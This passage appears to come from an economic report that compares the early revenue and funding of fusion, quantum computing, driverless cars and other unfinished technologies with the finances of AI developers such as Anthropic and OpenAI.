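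| Aeroplane | Early machines flew too briefly, and the inventors kept them secret | The Wrights' own money, then armies and the post office |
| Atomic bomb | Critical mass | A wartime government paid for everything |
| Penicillin | Doubt about whether it would work, and little interest from firms | Grants, then government research and military orders |

Only the bomb and the reactor had a threshold set by physics. A pile with a neutron multiplication factor of 0.99 could not sustain a chain reaction, and nobody could have sold the energy it produced. Geography set the minimum length of an ocean cable, which left some choice of route. In 1860 promoters surveyed a route through the Faroe Islands, Iceland and Greenland, on which the longest single cable would have been about 700 miles. This would have made the engineering much easier, but there was hardly any demand for telegrams in Greenland,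 so the first three sections would still have earned little until the fourth was finished.

Penicillin is the most worrying case for anyone who assumes that investors will find a valuable product quickly, because the obstacle was mostly psychological. The mould was cheap and Fleming had published his results in 1929, yet drug companies left it alone for a decade.

War alone is a poor explanation. In every case where it mattered, governments at war took the place of private customers, but the effect differed by technology. Penicillin would very likely have reached the market in peacetime, only later. Aeroplanes were already selling in small numbers by 1914. Of these products, only the bomb would never have had a private market, because only a government could want it.

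### Whether the bomb is the only clear case

Korzekwa treats the bomb as the clearest exception to his pattern of useless first versions, while Yudkowsky offers the Wright Flyer as another technology without a valuable predecessor. They are partly discussing different things. A clear case of sudden value requires both that the precursors earned very little and that the first full version was immediately worth a great deal.

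The atomic bomb crossed a technical threshold and jumped in value when it did, at least if value means what a government would pay. The Wright Flyer also crossed a technical threshold, but it earned almost nothing, as gliders had before it, and the brothers waited more than four years for an army contract. Income from aviation rose suddenly in 1914, because of a war rather than any single improvement in aircraft. If the Flyer counts as a clear case, so does nearly every invention whose first working model was useless.

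The Atlantic cable of 1866 is a better second example, and for a question about income it may be better than the bomb, because it had real customers who could have sent a letter by ship. Atlantic telegraphy earned practically nothing until July 1866 and then made a yearly profit of more than 25 per cent of its capital. The example is weaker if shorter cables and land lines count as precursors, because they had been selling for years, and telegraphy then earned money all along and simply reached a new market. If only ocean cables count, there were ten years of losses followed by a sudden profit. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second matches the experience of the people who put up the £350,000 in 1856.

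## Fusion, quantum computers and driverless cars: what unfinished technologies earn

Historians wrote about steam, radio and penicillin partly because these technologies succeeded. That bias doesn't affect fusion power, quantum computers and driverless cars, and companies record the early income from them before anyone knows whether they will succeed.

These examples are still somewhat biased toward technologies that rich backers already believe in, because there are no published accounts for ideas that never found an investor. But the failures among the funded technologies are easy to look up, and they already include an expensive one in driverless cars.

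The full version of each technology has to be defined first. For fusion, it is a power station that sells electricity to the grid at a price buyers will pay. For quantum computing, it is a machine that corrects its own errors and does valuable calculations more cheaply than an ordinary computer. For driverless cars, it is a car that can go nearly anywhere a person can drive, with nobody ready to take the wheel.

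### Fusion

Fusion releases energy by joining light atoms, usually two forms of hydrogen. No company sells electricity made this way, so investors pay for most of the work at private fusion companies. World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026) reports that 56 surveyed companies raised $4.48 billion in the year to July 2026 and $14.24 billion over six years. The American Nuclear Society's *Funding growth for private fusion companies* (2025) gives a higher total, about $15 billion by September 2025, presumably because it covers 77 companies.

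About 70 per cent of fusion firms expect a first plant to deliver commercial electricity by the 2030s, according to Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026). These firms are also asking investors for money, so their forecast deserves some suspicion.

#### Why a plant that nearly works sells nothing

In 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California became the first site to get more energy out of a fusion reaction than it took to start it, according to POWER's *Research Brings Results in Search for ‘Holy Grail’ of Clean Energy*. That counts only the laser energy that reached the target. About 2 megajoules went in and 3 came out, but the lasers drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid.

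A power station has to cover the whole electricity bill. Let Q be the energy that fusion releases divided by the energy the heaters put into the fuel. Suppose the heaters put in 50 megawatts and use 100 megawatts of electricity to do it, and the plant turns 40 per cent of all its heat into electricity. In megawatts, it then has

0.4 × 50 × (Q + 1) − 100 = 20Q − 80

left to sell. The table assumes that the plant runs for 8,000 hours a year and sells at $60 a megawatt-hour.

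| Q | Electricity left to sell | Yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (the plant buys 60 MW) | $0 |
| 4 | None | $0 |
| 5 | 20 MW | $10 million |
| 10 | 120 MW | $58 million |
| 25 | 420 MW | $202 million |

At Q = 1, the milestone that makes the news, this plant still has to buy a lot of electricity. It has electricity to sell only above Q = 4. If it cost $2 billion to build and investors wanted 8 per cent a year, it would need a Q of about 21 to pay them that return, even with no running costs.

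Fusion must pass one threshold to sell anything and a much higher one to make a profit. Between the two, revenue rises steadily with Q, without the sudden jump of a fission pile. But Q itself can rise quickly, because the reaction's products help heat the fuel.

#### What fusion companies can sell now

Fusion machines contain parts that other people want. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, the largest private fusion company, has supplied superconducting magnets to a fusion experiment at the University of Wisconsin, and the British company Tokamak Energy has a division that sells magnets. A laboratory magnet only has to produce a strong field, so it is just as useful whether or not a fusion plant ever runs.

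SHINE Technologies, also in Wisconsin, sells something closer to fusion itself. Its machines fire a beam of hydrogen at a target, which makes some of the atoms fuse and give off neutrons. The machines use far more energy than they release, but customers want the neutrons, for example to look for flaws inside metal parts. SHINE also sells a radioactive isotope for treating cancer, though this is made from material irradiated in ordinary fission reactors. The company plans to use the income from both to work towards fusion energy.

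SHINE's neutron sources pass the sale test as precursors of fusion power. Most fusion companies are private and publish no accounts, so it is hard to tell how much these side businesses earn or whether they cover their costs. The industry as a whole appears to fail the funding test, based on the investment figures.

Some customers have also promised in advance to buy electricity. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) reports that Google and the Italian energy company Eni have agreed to buy more than half the output of its first power station, which the company plans to connect to the grid in the early 2030s. Commonwealth has raised $4 billion. In July 2026 it was still assembling SPARC, the smaller machine meant to show net energy first.

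A promise to buy electricity that doesn't exist yet can't pass the sale test. Google and Eni are also investors in the company, so their contracts aren't fully independent evidence of demand. The contracts do help with funding, because a lender will take a plant more seriously if somebody has already agreed to buy its output, but a lack of demand for electricity was never fusion's main problem.

### Quantum computers

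An ordinary computer works with bits, each of which is 0 or 1, while a quantum computer works with *qubits*, which can be in a combination of both. This should let it solve a few kinds of problem, such as simulating molecules or breaking common codes, in far fewer steps. But qubits produce errors all the time.

Companies already sell quantum computers, and their revenue is growing. IonQ, an American company that builds them from charged atoms, reported revenue of $173.8 million for the third quarter of 2026 (IonQ, 2026), up from $39.9 million in the same quarter of 2025 (IonQ, 2025). The company expects $505 million to $515 million for the whole of 2026, whereas it expected at most $110 million for 2025.

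Much of IonQ's revenue growth came from acquiring SkyWater, which makes chips for other companies and brought in $83.5 million of the quarter's revenue. Revenue from the rest of IonQ slightly more than doubled, to $90.3 million, but that includes products other than quantum computers, such as atomic clocks.

Other listed companies have much less revenue. Quarterly results show about $22 million for D-Wave and about $5 million for Rigetti in the first nine months of 2025. Most of D-Wave's total came from one quarter, when it sold a machine to a German research centre.

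IonQ easily passes the sale test but fails the other two, even though it reported net income of $564 million for the third quarter of 2026. That profit is misleading. According to dpa-AFX's *IonQ Swings To Q3 Profit* (2026), it reflects an $896 million gain on warrants, which give their holders the right to buy shares at a fixed price. When warrants lose value, usually because the share price has fallen, the company books a gain. IonQ made an operating loss of $433 million, according to AktienCheck's *IonQ Aktie* (2026), and raised another $2 billion in October by selling shares.

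#### The error-correction threshold

Engineers can combine many unreliable qubits into one reliable *logical qubit* by repeatedly checking them against each other. But the extra qubits and the checks also introduce errors. If the error rate of each operation is above a certain level, adding qubits adds errors faster than the checks can remove them. Below that level, adding qubits makes the logical qubit much more reliable.

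For the surface code, one of the best-studied schemes, the threshold is an error rate of about 1 per cent. A rough rule for the error rate of a logical qubit in each round of checking is

0.1 × (p / 1%)^((d + 1)/2)

where p is the error rate of the physical operations and d is a measure of the code's size. Each logical qubit needs about 2d² physical ones.

| Physical qubits per logical qubit | Logical errors if p = 0.5% | Logical errors if p = 0.1% |
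|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 in 40 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 241 | 1 in 640 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,249 | 1 in 82,000 | 1 in 100 trillion |

A useful calculation may need billions of operations, so an error rate of 1 in 82,000 is far too high, while 1 in 100 trillion is easily low enough. The physical qubits in the last column are only five times better than those in the middle one. This large effect from a modest improvement is the closest thing in quantum computing to the threshold in Yudkowsky's reactor example.

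Google announced in December 2024 that one of its chips had crossed the error-correction threshold, with a logical error rate that roughly halved each time the engineers enlarged the code. In 2025 IonQ reported two-qubit operations that were 99.99 per cent accurate and claimed to be the first company with the precision needed for full error correction. Neither announcement brought a sudden rush of customers, because being below the threshold only means that more qubits will help, and companies still have to build them.

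The number of qubits required is very large but has been falling. In 2019 the Google researcher Craig Gidney and a colleague estimated that breaking a widely used form of encryption would take 20 million physical qubits. In 2025 Gidney cut the estimate to under a million, mostly through better methods of calculation. IonQ's newest system has 256 qubits, and the company aims for 2 million by 2030. Because the number a buyer needs can fall while machines grow, the date of the first useful calculation is hard to predict from hardware alone.

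#### What the buyers get

Governments and researchers are prominent customers of quantum computing companies. Rigetti has told investors that it depends heavily on government contracts. IonQ recently received a $28 million contract from DARPA, the American military's research agency, for 25 atomic clocks. It also received an order for a computer for a research centre run by the chip maker Nvidia. A laboratory that buys a quantum computer to study quantum computing can be satisfied with it even if it never outperforms a laptop on any useful task.

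There is little evidence that any buyer already gets answers from a quantum computer more cheaply than an ordinary computer could provide them. D-Wave advertises that the carmaker Ford Otosan cut the time it takes to schedule production from 30 minutes to under five. But D-Wave's system for such problems combines quantum and ordinary processors, and a fair test would compare it with the best ordinary software, which may be much faster than what the factory used before.

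DARPA's programme is probably the best guide to the current state of quantum computing. It is paying companies to help it find out whether anyone can build, by 2033, a quantum computer whose results are worth more than they cost. IonQ has reached the final stage, where it could receive up to $300 million. If there were already a clear case of a quantum computer producing cheaper answers, DARPA would hardly need to spend that much to find out whether it was possible.

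### Driverless cars

Driver assistance, such as automatic braking and steering that keeps a car in its lane, is already a large business. Mobileye, an Israeli company that sells chips and software for it, took in about $1.65 billion in 2024. The driver stays responsible, so a system that handles most situations is worth buying as long as the driver deals with the rest.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, sells rides in driverless cars. In February 2026 it was providing about 400,000 paid rides a week in six American cities, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). By late October it was providing more than 500,000 a week in 15 metropolitan areas, according to TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown* (2026).

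#### What Waymo earns and costs

Alphabet doesn't publish separate accounts for Waymo. It includes Waymo in a division called Other Bets, which had revenue of $372 million and an operating loss of $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Hong (2026) calculates in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that the division lost $5.50 for every dollar of revenue. But Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information* lists several other businesses in the division, including an internet provider and a drone delivery service, so neither the revenue nor the loss is Waymo's alone.

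Ride numbers give a better estimate of Waymo's revenue. om.co's *Is Waymo Worth $126 Billion?* (2026) puts the average fare at roughly $18, which at 500,000 rides a week comes to about $117 million a quarter. FutureSearch's *Waymo Profitability Forecast* (2026), by a forecaster who once worked at Waymo, puts the quarterly figure at about $130 million. By either estimate, rides bring in about a third of the division's revenue.

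Nobody outside the company knows how much of the loss is Waymo's, but its fundraising suggests that fares fall far short of its costs. Waymo raised $16 billion by selling shares in February 2026, including a reported $13 billion from Alphabet, and borrowed another $5 billion in October. Most of Alphabet's money comes from advertising, so advertising has funded a good part of Waymo's work on driverless cars.

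FutureSearch estimates that each fully equipped Jaguar in Waymo's existing fleet costs $150,000 to $200,000. It also cites a calculation that a $125,000 robotaxi making 30 trips a day earns back its price in a year, which implies that each trip leaves about $11 after running costs. Waymo's cars make about 20 trips a day, so at the same margin a $175,000 car would take about two years to pay for itself, before contributing anything to research or mapping.

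Waymo's newer model, the Ojai, is built on a vehicle that costs about $32,000. FutureSearch's calculation that the Ojai could pay for itself in three or four months seems too optimistic, because the $32,000 doesn't include Waymo's sensors and computers or the work of fitting them, and the import duty on the vehicle is more than its price. The Ojai should still be a good deal cheaper than the Jaguar.

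#### The 99 per cent car

Yudkowsky thought a car that could handle 99 per cent of road situations would be almost worthless, which is a reasonable view of a car that people can take anywhere. If 1 per cent of Waymo's rides ended with a stranded car, it would have to collect 5,000 cars every week. Waymo must do far better than that on the roads it serves.

It manages this partly by choosing the roads. According to Infobae's *Waymo cerró un préstamo de USD 5.000 millones* (2026), the cars run without a driver only inside areas that Waymo has already mapped. As an invented example, suppose a car completes 99 per cent of trips across a whole region, with a rate of 99.99 per cent in the easier 60 per cent of the region and 97.5 per cent in the rest. To serve the whole region, a company would need a driver in every car, but it could sell driverless rides in the easier districts without improving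 the car.

Restricting where and when a driverless car operates works only if the difficult situations occur in places or weather that the company can identify in advance. A boundary on a map would not help if the car's failures all came from children running into the road. The customer must also be willing to stay inside the boundary. A taxi passenger crossing town usually is, but someone who buys a car expects to drive it to their parents' house at Christmas. This is a good reason for the first driverless product to be a taxi service.

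Yudkowsky anticipated part of this when he imagined a new city with fenced roads for driverless cars. Waymo applied the idea more cheaply by choosing suitable streets in existing cities. Where it operates also depends on the law. Claims Journal reports that the company can sometimes go from mapping a city to selling rides in a few months, but that this takes much longer where there are no rules for robotaxis.

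Waymo also has people who give its cars remote guidance when the software can't resolve a situation. The company told an American senator in February 2026 that about 70 of them were on duty at any time, for a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars. Yudkowsky's 99 per cent car needs its own full-time checker, but Waymo has about one remote worker for every 43 cars, so it keeps most of the saving on drivers' wages.

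Waymo's cars still have trouble with rare situations. FutureSearch reports that Waymo has recalled its software over school buses, flooded roads and construction zones. In May 2026 it halted service in five cities because cars kept driving into floodwater, and it suspended motorway rides from May into July. Its daily trips in California fell from 47,205 in April to 44,964 in June. When the cars handle something worse than Waymo expected, it can reduce the service and keep selling the rest, but it loses revenue from the rides it stops offering.

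Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about whether an incomplete driverless car could find customers, but he has a better case on the size of the market so far. Waymo's rides bring in roughly $500 million a year, while passengers spent about $83 billion on Uber rides in 2024. Other successful companies using the same approach, such as China's Apollo Go with 250,000 trips a week, don't change this comparison much.

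#### Whether driver assistance paid for driverless service

Waymo made little use of driver assistance as a step towards the driverless car, and income from it didn't pay for Waymo's development. In 2013 Google's engineers tried driver assistance by lending employees cars that could drive themselves on motorways. They found that people who were supposed to be watching the road were using their phones, and in one case sleeping, so they gave up on driver assistance and went straight to developing a car that needed no driver. Waymo does benefit from cheaper cameras and radar, which carmakers buy in huge numbers.

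Tesla is trying the other route. It sells driver assistance to car owners and hopes to improve the same software until it needs no supervision. FutureSearch counts only 25 unsupervised Tesla robotaxis in October 2026, compared with about 3,600 active cars at Waymo, which has no comparable assistance business. Tesla could still catch up quickly if its software improves, since it has already sold millions of cars.

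Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, went from driverless rides to driver assistance. It was charging for driverless rides in San Francisco by 2022. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and California suspended the company's permit. Cruise later agreed to pay $1.5 million in a settlement with federal regulators for concealing data about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion, and moved the technical work into driver assistance for its own cars. It blamed the time and money needed to expand in a competitive market.

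Cruise closed even though it had paying customers, a rich owner and a product much like Waymo's. If driverless cars succeed, people looking back in 2050 may remember only Waymo's early fares.

### Molecular manufacturing

In the 1980s the engineer Eric Drexler proposed an *assembler*, a tiny machine that would build things, including copies of itself, by placing molecules precisely. No one has built one, and the chemist Richard Smalley argued that it was impossible because the machine's "fingers" wouldn't have room to handle single atoms.

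Products described as "nano" sell very well. Sunscreens contain tiny particles of zinc oxide, and battery makers buy carbon nanotubes. But manufacturers make these materials in bulk by ordinary chemical methods, without placing individual molecules, so they are not precursors of the assembler. Microscopes that can move single atoms are a better candidate, and laboratories buy them. The American company Zyvex, founded in 1997 to build an assembler, ended up selling tools and nanotube materials. These sales are very weak evidence about whether the assembler will ever exist.

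### Comparing revenue with investment

One way to compare the three main cases is to divide a year's revenue by the new money raised in about a year.

| | Yearly revenue | New money raised | Revenue per dollar raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private fusion companies | Nothing from electricity | $4.48 billion | 0 cents, plus any sales of parts |
| IonQ | About $510 million | $2 billion | About 25 cents |
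| Waymo | About $520 million | $21 billion | About 2.5 cents |

IonQ's figure is its forecast for 2026, and Waymo's is FutureSearch's quarterly estimate multiplied by four. Scaling IonQ's latest quarter without the chip factory up to a year lowers its ratio to about 18 cents.

It is hard to believe that quantum computing is ten times healthier than driverless taxis, as this measure suggests. Waymo's cars already do the job its customers pay for, whereas IonQ's buyers are mostly paying to learn about a machine that can't yet do the work they need. Waymo's ratio is low partly because its product works well enough to justify thousands of expensive cars and a dozen new cities. The ratio measures how much outside money a company needs, which may be a lot because the company is far from success or because it is expanding.

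The reasons customers buy are more informative. Waymo's customers want to get across town, and they would want the same from the full version, so its income should keep growing as it adds districts, cities and kinds of weather. That growth can still stall. Alphabet reported the same figure, more than 500,000 weekly rides, in April, July and October 2026, even though the number of cities kept rising. FutureSearch's median forecast is that Other Bets, the Alphabet segment that includes Waymo, won't reach $1 billion in quarterly revenue until November 2029.

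Fusion will probably earn next to nothing from electricity until a plant generates more than it uses, and magnet sales don't measure how close that is. After that, its income should rise slowly, over decades, because each power station takes years to build and the first ones may sell electricity at a loss. Investors or governments will have to fund fusion throughout the wait.

Quantum computing revenue is the hardest of the three to interpret. It could keep growing for years on research budgets alone, or fall sharply if governments lose patience, and neither would be much evidence about the full version. If large error-corrected machines do arrive, their first commercial buyers may come in stages, since some chemistry problems should need fewer qubits than others. We can't estimate the number of those buyers from today's customers, because most of today's customers are paying for something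 different from what those buyers would want.

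## What AI developers earn and spend

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now has about 150 times as much revenue as Waymo gets from rides. Most of its customers, like Waymo's passengers, want work done today, and they would want the same from the full version, artificial general intelligence (AGI).

### AI that earned money before chatbots

In 1980 the American computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation began using a program called XCON to check that customers' orders included the right parts. XCON was an *expert system*, a program that applies rules written by people. By 1986 it had processed about 80,000 orders, got 95 to 98 per cent of them right, and was saving Digital an estimated $25 million a year. Its mistakes were usually missing cables or wrong cabinets, which technicians could fix.

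XCON was expensive to maintain, because Digital's products kept changing and engineers had to revise about half the rules every year. Other firms' expert systems were also expensive to maintain, and they failed badly on cases nobody had written a rule for. Many of these firms had bought special computers to run the programs. The market for those computers collapsed in 1987, when ordinary workstations could run the programs for much less.

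Expert systems clearly passed the sale test, but they did little to pay for today's AI, which learns from data. They may not count as precursors to it under the standard used to rule out dynamite as an early atomic bomb.

Machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data, is a better candidate for an early version of AI that earned money. Google used it to predict which adverts people would click, and Amazon and Netflix used it for recommendations. These predictions could be useful even if most were wrong, because people ignore bad recommendations. In 2017 Google took in about $95 billion from advertising. Nobody can separate machine learning's share of that income, but an improvement of even 1 per cent would have been worth nearly $1 billion a year. That same year, Google researchers whose work was paid for by advertising published the transformer, the design behind today's language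 models.

### Revenue since 2023

Until autumn 2026, most published revenue figures for AI companies were *run rates*, meaning a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year. A fast-growing company's run rate is much higher than its revenue over the past year. Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying its usage fees from the last 28 days by 13 and adding 12 times its monthly subscription fees, according to OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1*.

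OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, passed a run rate of $20 billion in 2025, according to its finance chief, Sarah Friar, but its revenue for the whole year was $13.07 billion. The revenue figure comes from audited accounts that leaked through the journalist Ed Zitron. The Financial Times verified the accounts, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

Anthropic's figures are better because it had to publish a prospectus before selling shares to the public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October and added third-quarter results a week later. The annual figures below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge*, and the latest run rate from The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*.

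| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Run rate of $2 billion (company statement) | $41 million (audited) |
| 2024 | Run rate of $6 billion (company statement) | $386 million (audited) |
| 2025 | $13.07 billion (audited, leaked) | $4.59 billion (audited) |
| January to September 2026 | – | $33.24 billion (unaudited) |
| Latest run rate | Near $70 billion, September 2026 (unnamed sources) | $81 billion, 31 October 2026 (prospectus) |

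The $70 billion figure for OpenAI comes from an Axios report and deserves some caution, though a similar report about Anthropic has held up well. In August, a source told Reuters that Anthropic's run rate had topped $65 billion by the end of July, and the company's prospectus later reported $71 billion for the end of September.

Anthropic's quarter-on-quarter revenue growth slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 to 47 per cent in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the company fell behind OpenAI for a while because some of its models were unpopular, and expects growth to pick up again. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's coding tools is nearing saturation.

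Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. At 6 per cent, that comes to about $2 billion in nine months. These customers probably include rival AI companies that use Claude's answers to train their own models.

### Why coding tools sold early

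OpenAI built its business on ChatGPT subscriptions, while much of Anthropic's revenue comes from programming, as Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO* reports. The Business Times credits Claude Code in particular, an AI agent that can edit a program's files, run the program and try to fix what goes wrong. By the end of September, 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over the previous 12 months, up from about 1,500 nine months earlier.

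Coding tools found buyers before they were reliable. In 2022 the software company GitHub began charging programmers $10 a month for Copilot, which suggested the next few lines of code and originally ran on OpenAI's Codex. Programmers accepted only about 30 per cent of its suggestions. Suppose it takes three seconds to read a suggestion and 20 seconds to type the same code. At a 30 per cent acceptance rate, each three-second read saves an average of six seconds of typing, and the tool saves time overall at any rate above 15 per cent.

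An agent such as Claude Code takes on longer jobs, where a single mistake can ruin the result. Programmers already write automated tests for their software, which catch many of these mistakes with little effort. The agent can run the tests and try again before a person spends time on its work. Tests miss some errors, but they made an agent useful enough to buy long before customers could trust it to work unsupervised.

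In many other jobs, checking the work takes nearly as long as doing it. A lawyer who has to read every case an AI cites may save very little time. Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic's S-1* found the customer stories in the prospectus impressive in software, cybersecurity and the life sciences but weak elsewhere. That is roughly what one would expect if the time spent checking matters, but success stories chosen by a company are weak evidence, and other industries may just be slower to start using AI.

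### What the money goes on

AI companies spend most heavily on computing power, or *compute*, which they use to train new models and to run finished ones for customers (*serving*). *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) calculates the split below from the company's prospectus. The figures for free access and training are Tom's Hardware's own estimates.

| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
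|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent 88 cents serving customers for every dollar they paid. A year later it spent 15 cents. After also paying for marketing and fees to the cloud companies that resell Claude, it kept about 66 cents of each dollar.

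The improvement may partly reflect a shortage of compute. Customers wanted more than Anthropic could supply, so little of its compute sat idle. When it rented extra compute at short notice in the third quarter, it paid significantly more. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this cost $5 billion and helped turn a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million. Another $2 billion of third-quarter costs was a non-cash expense for matching employees' donations.

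OpenAI's leaked accounts show costs of $34 billion for 2025, or $2.60 for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic spent about $2.76 per dollar of revenue that year and $1.04 in the first nine months of 2026.

Anthropic's net loss of $104 billion for those nine months is probably less important than its size suggests, because $94.3 billion of it was a non-cash charge on notes that investors can convert into shares. When the company's value rises, the shares it owes these investors are worth more, so its accounts show a larger debt and therefore a loss. IonQ's profit came from the same kind of accounting in reverse.

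#### Data centres that do not exist yet

Anthropic spent only $482 million on buildings and equipment in the first half of 2026, because it rents nearly all its compute. Its contracts and leases for future years come to about $895 billion and run until 2045. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), $69.8 billion of this is due within 12 months.

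If revenue stayed at October's run rate of $81 billion, and fees and marketing took the same share as before, Anthropic would have about $66 billion left. That is $4 billion less than it owes for compute, and it would still have to pay its staff. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could easily cover the shortfall for one such year, but not for many. Nearly $450 billion falls due by the end of 2030, an average of more than $100 billion a year.

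Anthropic can leave some of these deals. It can cancel its contract with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice from early 2027. But it owes Google and Amazon large minimum payments whether or not it uses their machines. If AI revenue levels off, customers can stop paying Anthropic much sooner than Anthropic can stop paying its suppliers.

### Whether each model pays for itself

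Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that an AI company can lose money every year even though each of its models makes money. He explained this with an invented example in a 2025 interview. The table simplifies his example by leaving out serving costs, and adds a fourth year to show what happens if the company stops increasing its training budget.

| Year | Income from last year's model | Cost of training the next | Company's result |
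|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $0.1 billion | Loses $0.1 billion |
| 2 | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | Loses $0.8 billion |
| 3 | $2 billion | $10 billion | Loses $8 billion |
| 4 | $20 billion | $10 billion | Makes $10 billion |

Every model earns twice what it cost to train. The company loses more each year only because the next model costs ten times as much. In general, if each dollar spent on training brings in r dollars a year later, and the training budget grows by a factor of g each year, the company makes money only when r is greater than g.

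Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, while its research and development spending was about five times as high. The company made its first operating profit in the second quarter.

Anthropic doesn't publish what each model cost, so outsiders can only roughly compare its models' costs with their revenue. Models released between April and September brought in more than 80 per cent of the company's third-quarter revenue, or at least $13.6 billion. OnlyCFO's calculations imply that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion on research and development, including salaries, in the first half of the year. Even if all of that went into these models, their third-quarter revenue exceeded it.

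If Anthropic kept 66 cents of each dollar, as it did in the first half, the new models earned about $9 billion in the third quarter and would repay the $9.7 billion in a little over three months. A much harsher assumption is that all $5 billion of the expensive short-term compute went on serving customers. Anthropic would then have kept only about 37 cents of each dollar, and repayment would take about six months.

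So Amodei's claim looks plausible for these models. But the check leaves out older research these models relied on, and it counts some spending that was for later models. It also covers only models that succeeded. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* quotes Anthropic's warning that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed".

A more serious objection is that Anthropic can't choose to stop training new models. If models lose most of their customers within a year, training the next one is an ordinary cost of staying in business, much like revising XCON's rules. OnlyCFO counts half of research and development as part of the cost of sales, which reduces Anthropic's gross margin from about 85 to 55.5 per cent. Counting all of it would leave about 26 per cent of revenue, which wouldn't cover marketing and administration.

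A company would therefore find it hard to reach Amodei's fourth year alone. If it froze its training budget, it would make high profits for a few months and then lose customers to rivals with better models, just as a railway that stopped expanding in the 1840s lost passengers to new lines nearby. Companies could all collect the profits if they slowed down together, or if better models stopped attracting customers, perhaps because the old ones were good enough.

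### Predicting revenue from capability

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests of AI into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo leads, observed that revenue had risen about tenfold for every 15 points on this index. Each point would then go with about 17 per cent more revenue. A forecaster can turn an expected gain of E points into a revenue forecast with

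future revenue = current revenue × 10^(E/15)

The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic is about $150 billion. It would grow tenfold with every 15-point rise in the index, so a 45-point rise would take it to $150 trillion, more than the $118 trillion the whole world produced last year. If the index rose by 15 points a year, this would take three years.

Unless AI also made the world economy much larger, the relation would have to fail before then. It could also fail much sooner. Capability and revenue have both risen over time, but so has nearly everything else about AI, including public awareness of it. Businesses would probably have kept buying more AI for a while even if models had stopped improving in 2025. A few years of data can't show how much of the revenue growth came from better models.

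Even if better models did cause most of the revenue growth, a company's revenue depends on its rivals as well as its own score. Anthropic's models improved in the third quarter, but its revenue grew at a pace that would make it less than five times as large after a year. If Mowshowitz is right, this was partly because OpenAI's models improved more. If several companies reach the same score, they may cut prices until customers get nearly all the benefit.

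The relation also assumes that companies sell their best work. Anthropic already uses far more compute for training, research and its own purposes than for customers. Claude wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's own code in September 2026, according to Mint, and none of that counts as revenue. If AI becomes very good at AI research, a developer might earn more in the long run by using it in-house than by selling it, and its revenue could stall while its models became much more capable.

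### Who is paying for the next version

Today's AI has passed the sale test by a wider margin than any other unfinished technology in this report, but people disagree about whether it has passed the profit test. Mowshowitz calls Anthropic profitable because its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. It still made an operating loss of $693 million in that half because it pays employees partly in shares, which are a cost to shareholders but use no cash. OpenAI lost $20.9 billion on its operations in 2025. Serving customers appears to be profitable, and individual models probably are too, but neither company has yet made an operating profit over a full year.

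Anthropic's revenue covered 36 per cent of its operating costs in 2025, and OpenAI's covered 38 per cent. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue covered 96 per cent of its operating costs, including the cost of training new models. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion.

Anthropic still needed investors, because it plans to spend much more on later models. In November it sold 956 million shares at $83 each and gave its banks an option on another 147 million, which they used in full before the sale closed (Anthropic 2026). Together with a private sale of $26 billion, this raised about $118 billion before fees, roughly three and a half times its revenue for the first nine months of the year. Even unspent, the money helps persuade suppliers that Anthropic will be able to pay for data centres they haven't built yet.

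The buyers in the private sale were AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, most of which sell chips or compute to Anthropic. The suppliers' investment therefore helps pay for what Anthropic buys from them. OpenAI has a similar arrangement with Microsoft, an investor that received close to half of the $34 billion OpenAI spent in 2025.

Lenders fund part of the next version of Anthropic's AI before its customers pay for it, and this borrowing doesn't appear in Anthropic's accounts. The companies that build its data centres often borrow to do so, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may get less capacity, or get it later, if they can't borrow.

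### How the predictions of 2018 and 2021 have done

Companies have sold weaker versions of AI first, as Christiano expected in 2018. Nobody has yet made the absurd profits he predicted for a system slightly worse than AGI, but that is evidence against his prediction only if today's AI is such a system.

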